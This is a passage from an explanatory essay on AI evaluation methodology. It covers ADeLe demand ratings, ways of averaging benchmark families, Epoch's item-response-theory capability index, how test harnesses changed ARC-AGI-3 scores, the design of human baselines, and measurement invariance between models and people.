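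An evaluator can compare the resulting profile with a question's demands to see why a model would fail the question, which a benchmark failure alone doesn't show. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2.

A model's score for one ability can still depend on its other abilities. The natural science curve excludes questions that demand more of another ability than of natural science, but it includes questions that demand the same level of both. A question at level 4 for both science and logic counts towards both curves, so weak logic can lower the science score. The fit also includes an invented point, a success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half of the total weight. This point should have little effect on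 the estimate for a model whose success rate falls below 50% within the tested range, but it has a good deal of effect for a model that still answers most level 5 questions correctly.

The ratings are probably most useful for finding out what existing benchmarks measure. One set of civil service exam questions is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also depends considerably on several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time had a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish between models that are all well above that range or all well below it. Most of the 20 benchmarks required no mind modelling. The social scores come from only about 300 questions, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about their finding that reasoning models did better on them.

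*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the version that Nature published in 2026, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another. The average of the two scores would mostly reflect how many easy and hard questions the tests contained.

### How well the demands predict success

If the scales capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using only the demand ratings and the chance of guessing wrong. They compared each one with a predictor that used numerical summaries of the words in each question, and with a language model trained on the full text of the questions.

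Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

| Predictor | Tasks seen in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Summaries of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
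| Language model trained on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings do no better than the trained language model, though they take far fewer resources to use. They do better than it on new benchmarks, which is more useful because an evaluator usually wants to know how a model will handle untried questions. But their predictions are still less accurate on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC drops from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it drops only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Current models are stronger than o1, so they would need even harder ones.

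Microsoft's summary gives the accuracy as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the AUROC of 0.88, which doesn't mean 88% of the predictions are correct.

ADeLe's accurate predictions are also only weak evidence that its 18 scales measure separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues got similar accuracy from six of the scales, so the other twelve may add detail to a model's profile without improving predictions much. ADeLe doesn't meet DeepMind's requirement to keep tests private, because its questions come from public benchmarks. An atypicality rating estimates the risk that a model has seen a question, but can't remove that risk.

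Someone scoring a family could sensibly use the method to rate the candidate tests first, then keep the questions on which that family's demands are higher than those of any other family. That might have excluded much of the civil service exam from a reasoning score before any model took it.

### Combining results within a family

The simplest family score is the average of the test scores, but even good tests can differ in how much a model can score by guessing. Guessing alone would give 25% on a four-option test, so a score of 40% on that test shows less ability than 40% on a test with open answers. The two scores can be compared after correcting each to (score − c)/(1 − c), where c is the score from guessing. The 40% on the four-option test then becomes 20%.

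Near-duplicate tests are another problem. If a mathematics family contains three algebra tests and one geometry test, a plain average gives algebra three quarters of the weight, probably without anyone intending it. Averaging the algebra tests into one score first avoids this.

Even then, percentages from different families can't be compared directly. Zhou and colleagues point out that 70% on a group of logic tests doesn't show more ability than 50% on a group of metacognition tests, because the metacognition tests may be harder. The ten-domain scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoids this problem by basing its points on what a well-educated adult can do. Their 2025 results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (released in 2023) and GPT-5, show how much a total score can leave out.

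| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points, from 27 to 57, and almost two thirds of the increase came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Scores for speed and the two long-term memory domains did not change. A reader who saw only the totals might assume that GPT-5 was about twice as good in every domain.

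### What averaging hides between families

An arithmetic mean lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. This is reasonable when each task needs only one ability. If half of a company's tasks need only reading and half need only memory, a model that succeeds at 90% of the reading tasks and 40% of the memory tasks will complete 65% overall. But if every task needs both abilities, and failures in one are unrelated to failures in the other, the model will complete 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%.

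The geometric mean penalizes low scores more than the arithmetic mean does. For ten domains, it is the tenth root of the product of the scores. With each domain scored as a percentage, GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57, but its geometric mean is 0 because it scored zero on memory storage. If it had scored 10% in that domain, its geometric mean would have been about 49, while its arithmetic mean would have risen only to 58.

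The geometric mean is therefore very sensitive to how graders treat scores near zero. People award these points by hand, so a lenient grader who gave GPT-5 one point for memory storage would raise its geometric mean from 0 to about 49.

One proposed penalty for imbalance avoids settling on a single kind of average. It uses a formula that covers several kinds:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

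where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further still. The penalised score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

The proposal gives GPT-5 about 24% and GPT-4 about 7%. It uses a total of 58 for GPT-5, not the published 57, and the scores in the table above give about 22%. Both GPT-5 figures are less than half of its ordinary total, mainly because M(p) is 0 for half of the range of p whenever any domain has a score of 0. If GPT-5 scored one point out of ten for memory storage, its penalised score would rise from about 22% to about 48%.

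If the aim is to measure general ability, it seems right that a system with no long-term memory should lose more than a tenth of its score. But a measure that more than doubles because of one point mostly measures whether the model scored zero on any ability. For most purposes, the ten separate scores, with the lowest highlighted, would be more informative than any of these averages.

### Comparing models that took different tests

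So far, every model has taken the same tests. In practice, old and new models often have few tests in common. Item response theory, which Burnell and colleagues suggest as a more robust way to calculate faculty scores, can handle this. It is a statistical model of the chance of a correct answer, given the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty. A common version is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

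where P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is ability, b is difficulty, and a is the slope, or how sharply the chance rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

The same formula can describe scores on whole tests. Suppose model A scores 73% on a test of difficulty 0, model B scores 50% on a test of difficulty 2, and both tests have a slope of 1. The formula gives A an ability of 1 and B an ability of 2, so B is more able despite its lower percentage. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on the easier test and A would score 27% on the harder one.

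Estimating how difficult the tests are relative to each other requires models that have taken both. If model C scores 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one, the harder test must be 2 units more difficult. Without this overlap, nobody could tell whether B's 50% came from a weak model on an easy test or a strong model on a hard one.

### How Epoch's index links benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The method fits the formula above to whole benchmarks, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Each model gets one capability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The slope depends on how much the questions within a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the score rises steeply once a model reaches that level.

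The data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, but this one has 1,324, about 19%. It leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark to another. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

Many sets of numbers fit equally well, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 means that on a benchmark with a slope of 1 where GPT-4 scores 50%, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would score 74%. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 66% more capable,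 since a different choice of zero would change that percentage. Epoch's published index uses the same method with newer data and a different numerical scale.

The single number works fairly well. On average, it explains 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also compared it with estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The single number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these times, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data to compare.

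Estimates are less reliable for the newest benchmarks because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat and a large difference in capability barely changes the score. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. The basic formula also doesn't account for guessing. A model that picks at random scores 25% on a four-option test, and with a slope of 1, the formula places its capability only 1.1 units below the test's difficulty.

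### What one index leaves out

The index can't show which families a model is good at, because Ho and colleagues assume that one number describes all of a model's abilities. They say that this is untrue and that they chose it for simplicity. Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in reasoning and 1 in social tasks, and takes one test of each, both with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. It scores 73% on the reasoning test and 27% on the social one. The single capability value that best fits these scores is 2. A model with an ability of 2 in both families would score 50% on each test and get the same capability value.

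If the collection had nine such reasoning tests and only one social test, the specialised model's capability would rise to about 2.8, while the balanced model's would stay at 2. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their 38 benchmarks probably lean towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. A model could therefore fall behind on social tasks with little effect on its index.

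The errors in predicting a model's scores contain some information about families. On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted from its capability, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities. They also cite Greg Burnham's principal component analysis of nearly the same data, in which the second component combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Burnham called this component "Claudiness" because Claude models often have this profile.

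One improvement is to fit the formula to each family separately, which would give the specialised model its 3 and its 1. This requires enough models that have taken several tests within the same family, and a social family will often have too few such models. Each family's scale would also have its own zero and unit, so an evaluator could say which of two models is better at social tasks, but not whether a model is better at social tasks than at reasoning.

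ADeLe partly solves this. Item response theory estimates difficulty from the results of all the models in the table, so adding new models can shift the estimates for old ones. In ADeLe, the written descriptions fix the levels in advance, and each model's abilities come from its own results alone. But this makes the scores depend on the descriptions. A model with an ability of 4 in both logic and mind modelling is equally good at the two only if the descriptions make the levels equally demanding.

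### Tools, effort and harness

Test conditions can matter more than any of these calculations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September 2026 results of OpenAI's flagship model on a benchmark of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win in few actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

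With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can still use earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

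| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures also come from different effort levels. The harness makes a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points with the Standard harness and less than 1 with the Provider Adapter. A researcher who used only one harness would therefore conclude that extra reasoning is very valuable in these games or that it hardly matters, depending on the harness.

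OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

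These results also make it unclear which family the benchmark belongs to. With the Standard harness, a model has to choose what to write down and then rebuild its plans from its notes, so the score depends heavily on memory and organisation. The Provider Adapter handles much of that work, which leaves exploring and planning as the main difficulty. Astra's near-perfect scores with the Provider Adapter suggest that it could work out almost all the games, and that most of its failures with the Standard harness came from problems with memory and organisation. Treating the 62.7% as a pure reasoning score would therefore underrate Astra's reasoning.

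Tools can change what a test measures even more. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then wrote others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A family score that includes this result would partly measure programming ability.

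Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and the parts may not be separable. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it. ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of result. Its Standard harness is meant for comparing models from different developers, and its Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer provides. The Provider Adapter result is more useful to a customer who will have those features, as long as the test still distinguishes between the models on offer.

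Mixing the two leads to bad comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement. The Next Web also reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. With the best harness built for each model, Astra and Opus 5 score almost the same on ARC-AGI-3, although their scores with the Standard harness are far apart.

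Burnell and colleagues warn that a model can give very different results when it repeats the same task, especially one with many steps, so an evaluator should run each test several times and report the spread. Choosing the effort level in advance also helps, because picking the highest of several scores tends to favour lucky ones. The 99.9% was the best of six Provider Adapter results.

A comparison across families also requires keeping the test conditions the same for each family where possible. If a model has a calculator and a code interpreter for the mathematics tests but not for the social tests, the tools will raise its mathematics score relative to its social score. An evaluator can measure this effect by running the mathematics tests again without the tools.

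## Measuring human performance on the same tasks

A score of 70% on a reasoning family could be impressive or poor by human standards. To find out, an evaluator has to give the same tests to people, and the answer depends on which people take them. Suppose three groups do so, and the scores in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points:

| Comparison group | Group average | Percentile of a model that scores 70% |
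|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | 55% | 84th |
| University graduates | 70% | 50th |
| Specialists | 85% | 16th |

All three percentiles are correct, so a developer could report that the model outscores 84% of adults, while a critic could report that it outscores 16% of specialists. The bell curve is only a rough guide, since it would put 16% of the specialists above full marks. With real data, counting how many people the model outscored is safer.

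### DeepMind's proposal

Burnell and colleagues propose a standard comparison group for DeepMind's ten faculties, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). The sample is meant to cover the range of human ability among people who have had the chance to develop it, which usually takes adulthood and some schooling. Participants get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the AI system. The evaluator then scores every person and the system on each faculty, and reports the percentage of people the system outscored.

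Converting a model's scores to human percentiles makes scores from different families comparable. If a model scores 70% in logic, better than 40% of people, and 50% in metacognition, better than 80% of them, metacognition is its stronger faculty by human standards. Agreeing on the human comparison group in advance also stops developers from picking whichever group makes their model look best.

Percentiles on several faculties are harder to interpret together. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample on each, but it may be a different half for each faculty. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, roughly the figure Ilić and Gignac give for mental tests in people, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A system that scored this well would be much more of an all-rounder than an ordinary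 person.

The proposal deliberately leaves out adults who finished school early. They would probably score lower on many of the tests, so including them would raise a system's percentile somewhat. Other groups can be left out by accident, because a "representative" sample often matches the population on only a few traits. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), a study of fake product reviews, tested UK adults from the recruitment platform Prolific. Its sample matched the national population by age, sex and ethnicity, but may not have matched it by education or occupation. It also excluded people who never sign up for paid online studies.

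A sample from one country also can't stand for people everywhere. In *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, Ivanova (2024) recommends that researchers who test AI systems with psychological methods say which human population serves as the reference. This matters most for social ability, where the right response to an insult or a late reply may differ between countries.

A representative sample can also miss rare skills. A sample of 300 adults may not include a professional negotiator, so a model at the 99th percentile for social cognition could still be worse at negotiating than any competent buyer. The manufacturer that wants a model to negotiate the price of parts would learn more by comparing the model with its own purchasing staff. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will capture the full scope of human ability, and they would want to further scrutinize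 a system that reached the 99th percentile on everything.

### How many people and how many questions

Burnell and colleagues ask for a large sample but give no number. If a model outscores 84% of a sample of 50 people, the figure for the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 94%. With 400 people, the range narrows to about 80% to 88%. Showing that a model ranks near the top of the population also takes a large sample. A model that outscored everyone in a sample of 100 might still be worse than 3% of the population. To show with 95% confidence that it had reached the 99th percentile, it would have to outscore everyone in a sample of about 300.

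Each person also has to answer enough questions. Suppose adults' true scores on a test average 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but each person answers only 20 questions. Luck then adds an error of about 11 points to each score, which widens the observed standard deviation to about 15 points. A model that scores 70% on a very long version of the test appears to be at the 84th percentile, but it is 1.5 standard deviations above average in true scores, at about the 93rd percentile. A short human test therefore makes strong models look closer to average than they are. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the variance due to luck from the observed variance (15² − 11² is about 10²).

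Short tests are common because people's time is expensive. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 people recruited through Prolific completed an average of 18 tasks in 53 minutes and were paid £15 an hour. At that pace, 20 tasks for each of DeepMind's ten faculties would take about ten hours per person, and testing 300 people would cost roughly £45,000 in pay alone. Each person would also need several sessions because people, unlike algorithms, get tired, as Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*.

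A cheaper design gives each person a different small set of questions. This works well for estimating the average, but it provides little information about any one person's ability, so it is a poor basis for percentiles.

The model's score is also uncertain. A score of 70% on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 79%. Among adults whose scores average 55% with a standard deviation of 15 points, that range runs from roughly the 65th percentile to the 95th. This is somewhat too wide, because an unusually easy set of questions would have raised the people's scores too. A practical way to combine these uncertainties is to resample the people, the questions and the model's repeated runs many times and report the resulting range of percentiles.

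### Pay, time and outside help

A human baseline is only useful if participants try. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* recruited from a pool of people experienced in evaluating AI models, accepted only those with an approval rate of at least 80% on earlier Prolific work, and used attention checks to exclude careless participants. These precautions improve the data but make the sample less like the general public.

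The participants could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. This rule is sensible for measuring how well people work in practice, but the scores partly reflect the AI tools, so they can't be used to compare a model with people working unaided. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, which makes heavy chatbot use more laborious but doesn't prevent it. An evaluator who needs unaided scores would do better to test people in a supervised room.

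Paying for correct answers encourages effort, but when people have a fixed amount of time, it can also encourage them to skip hard puzzles, which lowers the measured human score. Suppose a participant in a 90-minute session earns $5 per solved puzzle. Ten more minutes on a hard puzzle might give a 30% chance of solving it, worth $1.50 on average. In the same ten minutes, the participant could try four new puzzles and earn $10 by solving half of them. Evaluators can avoid this incentive by using a fixed set of puzzles, with a bonus for each correct answer and no time pressure. They should still record how long people take, since a model that matches them after an hour of computation differs from one that does so in a minute.

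### The average person and the best of several

Many benchmarks have no human baseline, and assuming that people would score near 100% can be misleading. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured how often people agreed with the official answers on nine benchmarks of common sense, social judgement and theory of mind. They sampled 30 questions from each benchmark and gave them to 117 people from Prolific. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below chance. A model that scored 80% on these tests would agree with the answer key more often than people did, but someone who assumed a human score of 100% would call it subhuman.

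*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

Real human data can also give an inflated standard, as in ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When the benchmark launched, ARC Prize (2025) listed two human scores: 60% for the average panel member and 100% for "at least 2 humans".

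Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people for *ARC-AGI-2* in 90-minute sessions in a conference room. They paid participants $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each correct task. The participants attempted 1,848 test grids in total, but each person saw only about 33 on average. A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts.

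The 100% therefore results from how the researchers chose the tasks. It shows that some ordinary people can solve each task, so a model's failures can't be blamed on impossible puzzles. But it isn't any person's score. If nine people each had a 60% chance of solving any given task, 99.6% of the tasks would be solved by at least two of them. A model with the same 60% chance would do equally well if it had nine independent tries at each task and needed only two successes. Comparing the model's single score with the 100% therefore compares one test taker with a group.

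Even the average is hard to pin down:

| Human figure for ARC-AGI-2 | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 62% | All attempts at test grids, including tasks that the researchers later dropped |
| 66% | Attempts at test grids, as reported after selection |
| 75% | Attempts averaged by task, as reported after selection |
| 60% | The panel average that ARC Prize listed beside the models' scores |
| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the 120 "semi-private" tasks used to rank models |

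The outside estimate of 48 to 53% comes from an essay, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*. A chart in the technical report suggests that an average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task, and ARC Prize says that about nine or ten people attempted each one. The estimate would match the official 60% if only eight people had attempted each task, so the gap may just reflect a different count. The essay suggests that the 75% figure is higher because it includes many easy tasks meant for training.

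Other features of the study push the average in opposite directions. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a task lasting more than five seconds as an attempt, which lowers the average because a participant who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on had failed it. Selecting tasks that at least two participants solved raises the average, because some tasks qualify by luck and look easier than they are. If only one person in nine can solve a certain kind of task, at least two out of nine participants will still solve it about 26% of the time.

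The choice between the two human scores changes the conclusion about AI. The essay reports that Gemini Deep Think, a Google system, scored 85%. That is far above the average participant's score, whichever average is used, but below the 100% human score.

Similar gaps appear in other puzzle benchmarks. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each task from the original ARC-AGI to ten people online, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. The average score on the public evaluation tasks was about 64%. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies, reports a human average of 69%, though 96% of its tasks were solved by at least two people. It kept the eight tasks that fewer than two people solved, including one that depends on Kepler's second law, which only one of the six participants knew. Keeping such tasks avoids inflating the human score, but it also means that the test partly measures knowledge of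 physics.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 people on the benchmark, which consists of games without instructions. It calls the benchmark 100% solvable by humans because at least two people beat each game. But in the 25 public games, players finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

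ARC Prize scores a player by comparing the number of actions they take on each level with a human standard. It first used the second-best player, but found that one lucky early choice could decide the result, so it switched to the median player. The median is closer to "typical human play", but it presumably covers only the people who completed the level. In the game that only 2 of 14 players finished, the typical player has no action count for the last level. A model that scores 100% has therefore done better than a typical member of the public, who fails to finish many of the games.

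### Unequal preparation

People and models may take the same questions after different amounts of preparation. Andrew Lampinen's *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022) examines a comparison in which the human participants had received training on the task and the models had not. The task involved nested grammar, as in "The letters that the lawyer whom the judges admire wrote are missing", where the reader has to connect "are" with "letters" across two other clauses. The models are long out of date, but the problem can affect any comparison.

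Suppose people score 60% on such sentences before training and 80% after, and a model scores 70% without any such training. The model looks worse than people if the evaluator uses the trained group, and better if they use the untrained one. It would be fairer to train neither, or to train the people and put similar examples in the model's prompt. Ivanova recommends this kind of matching. If people need instructions to do well, the model should get them too, and if people do well without practice, a model with human-level performance should do well without examples.

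Researchers cannot equalise everything that happened before the session. A model has been trained on far more text than any person has read, and that text may include the test itself. Ivanova therefore advises against using well-known questions, even with small changes. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize let each person play each game only once, so that nobody could improve by repeating it.

It also helps to separate practice with the test from practice with the equipment. Chollet and colleagues gave participants a tutorial on the software before the puzzles began. Without it, some people would have lost points for not finding the right button, which has little to do with reasoning.

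### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish what someone knows or can do (competence) from what they actually do on a particular occasion (performance). Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers had neglected this distinction when comparing people with machines. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. They may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

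A test can hide a machine's ability in a similar way. Firestone describes image-recognition programs that labelled a meaningless pattern of bars as a "crossword puzzle". People free to give any answer would never call it that, but the programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague had people choose from a few of the same labels, they chose the machine's label more often than chance, so some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from the answer format.

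Making allowances doesn't always remove a difference. A chimpanzee can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one sign language instead, and it still failed to learn the grammar. In Firestone's comparable example for machines, nine image-recognition networks could barely tell whether two shapes were the same, even after training. People and machines chose between the same two answers, and poor eyesight couldn't explain why people did better. Firestone concluded that this difference was probably real, at least for networks of that kind. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

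The distinction between competence and performance applies to the human baseline too. A tired participant who misreads a question has performed below their competence, and an underpaid one may not have tried. It would be inconsistent to blame a model's mistakes on a bad prompt while treating every human mistake as a lack of ability.

### Identical conditions or suitable ones

Researchers disagree about what equal conditions require. Ivanova recommends testing people and models under the same conditions by default, and highlighting and justifying any departure. Burnell and colleagues agree. ARC Prize took this approach for ARC-AGI-3, giving people and models the same opening text and list of possible actions.

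Firestone agrees that evaluators should often make conditions more alike, but thinks that identical tests can be unfair. One experiment tested people and image-recognition networks on small pieces of photographs that had been chosen through experiments on people. People could recognise the object until the piece shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy collapsed, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. When Christina Funke and colleagues used pieces chosen by a network, the network's accuracy collapsed just as sharply, so the seemingly basic difference in how the two see had come from using identical pictures. Their paper *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) uses another case study to show how a human point of view can bias the interpretation of such results.

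The main danger of adapting conditions is that it gives researchers too much freedom. Someone who tries 50 prompts and reports the best one has given the model 50 chances, while the people had one set of instructions. A researcher who wants the model to fail can stop after the first prompt. One remedy is to develop the prompt and the human instructions on practice questions, with similar effort for both, and leave them unchanged during the real test.

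Tools raise the same difficulty. Giving both humans and models internet access turns a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching, but results without it don't show how well either would do at work.

Whether to test models and humans under identical conditions depends on the claim. A manufacturer that wants to know whether a model gets better prices than its buyers should have both negotiate with the same suppliers over the same week, each with their normal tools. Whether the model would do better with a different prompt matters only if someone will write that prompt. A researcher who claims that models can't understand what a supplier wants has to rule out other reasons for their failure, which may require a test designed for models. Identical conditions are still the better default, because readers can see what the evaluator did. Where the two approaches might give different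 results, running both would show how much of the gap comes from the conditions. Even then, equal scores may not reflect the same ability.

### Reporting the baseline

Readers often can't judge a human baseline because the report leaves out basic facts. Cowley and colleagues note that studies may omit the number of people tested or their level of expertise. Ying and colleagues found that a surprising number of benchmarks and evaluations are presented as measures of human-like performance even though no human data was collected for them.

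Several groups have proposed standards. Wei and colleagues published recommendations specifically for human baselines in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) combines such recommendations into 28 reporting criteria for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. For a human baseline, the criteria cover the number of people, their qualifications and recruitment, their scores with a measure of uncertainty, the time and resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. To meet the standard, developers have to include this information in their own report on the model, even if they use a published benchmark whose human results are easy to find elsewhere.

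STREAM also asks developers to state whether they set the score thresholds for a dangerous capability before or after running the test. The same rule would be useful for human comparison groups, because a developer who has already seen a model score 70% can look for a group that averages 55%.

For that model, a good report would state that 320 adults from a named country, all with at least an upper secondary education, answered the same 200 questions over two supervised sessions. It would describe their pay, practice and tools, and state that the model outscored 84% of them, with an uncertainty range of 80% to 88% that accounts only for the sampling of people. It would also include the individual scores, so that readers interested in graduates or specialists could recalculate the percentile for those groups.

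## Testing whether one test measures the same ability in models and people

A person's test score supports conclusions about more than the test questions themselves, because the test makers tried the questions on other people first. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, test makers usually write a large bank of questions, give them to a sample of students, and keep the ones that separate stronger students from weaker ones. Choosing questions this way doesn't guarantee that they also separate stronger models from weaker ones, or that a model that passes can do the other things a passing student can do.

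In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the arm has no pulse. The comparison suits personality tests better than ability tests, since a model can actually solve an algebra problem. It is uncertain, though, how far anyone can generalise from the problems it solved.

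A human baseline doesn't remove this uncertainty. If a model outscored 84% of a sample of adults, that result holds whatever the test measures, but concluding that the model reasons better than 84% of them also requires measurement invariance.

### Equal loadings and equal intercepts

The standard equation for a score on one question or one test, which Sühr and colleagues use, is

X = α + λξ + ε

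where X is the score, ξ the ability and ε the error. The intercept α is the expected score of a test taker whose ability is zero, which usually means the human average. The loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. In the strict definition, a test is invariant if people and models with the same ability have the same distribution of scores. The intercept, the loading and the typical size of the error then all have to match.

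Suppose that in people, a reasoning test follows the equation score = 50 + 10 × ability, with ability in human standard deviations. A person who scores 70 has an ability of 2. What a model's 70 means depends on the equation for models:

| Equation for models | Ability of a model that scores 70 | Difference in ability between two models 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 50 + 10 × ability (the same as for people) | 2 | 1 |
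| 60 + 10 × ability (higher intercept) | 1 | 1 |
| 50 + 5 × ability (lower loading) | 4 | 2 |

When loadings are equal, as in the second row, a 10-point gap between two models reflects the same difference in ability as a 10-point gap between two people. Comparing a model with a person requires equal intercepts too, because every model in that row gets 10 points that don't come from ability. Equal intercepts alone are of little use, since in the third row a model and a person with the same score have the same ability only if that score is 50.

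Statistical tests of invariance cannot detect an advantage that makes every question easier for models by the same amount. Researchers can't observe ability directly and have to estimate it from the same answers, so the results look exactly as they would if models had more ability. The typed version of Digit Span may be an example, because typing helps a model with every question. No analysis of the original scores could reveal this advantage, but giving people the typed version too would.

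### Differential item functioning

Researchers can find a question that is inconsistent with the rest of the test. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces the idea to a 1979 definition, under which a question (or "item") is unbiased if people with the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whichever group they belong to. An item that fails this condition shows differential item functioning (DIF).

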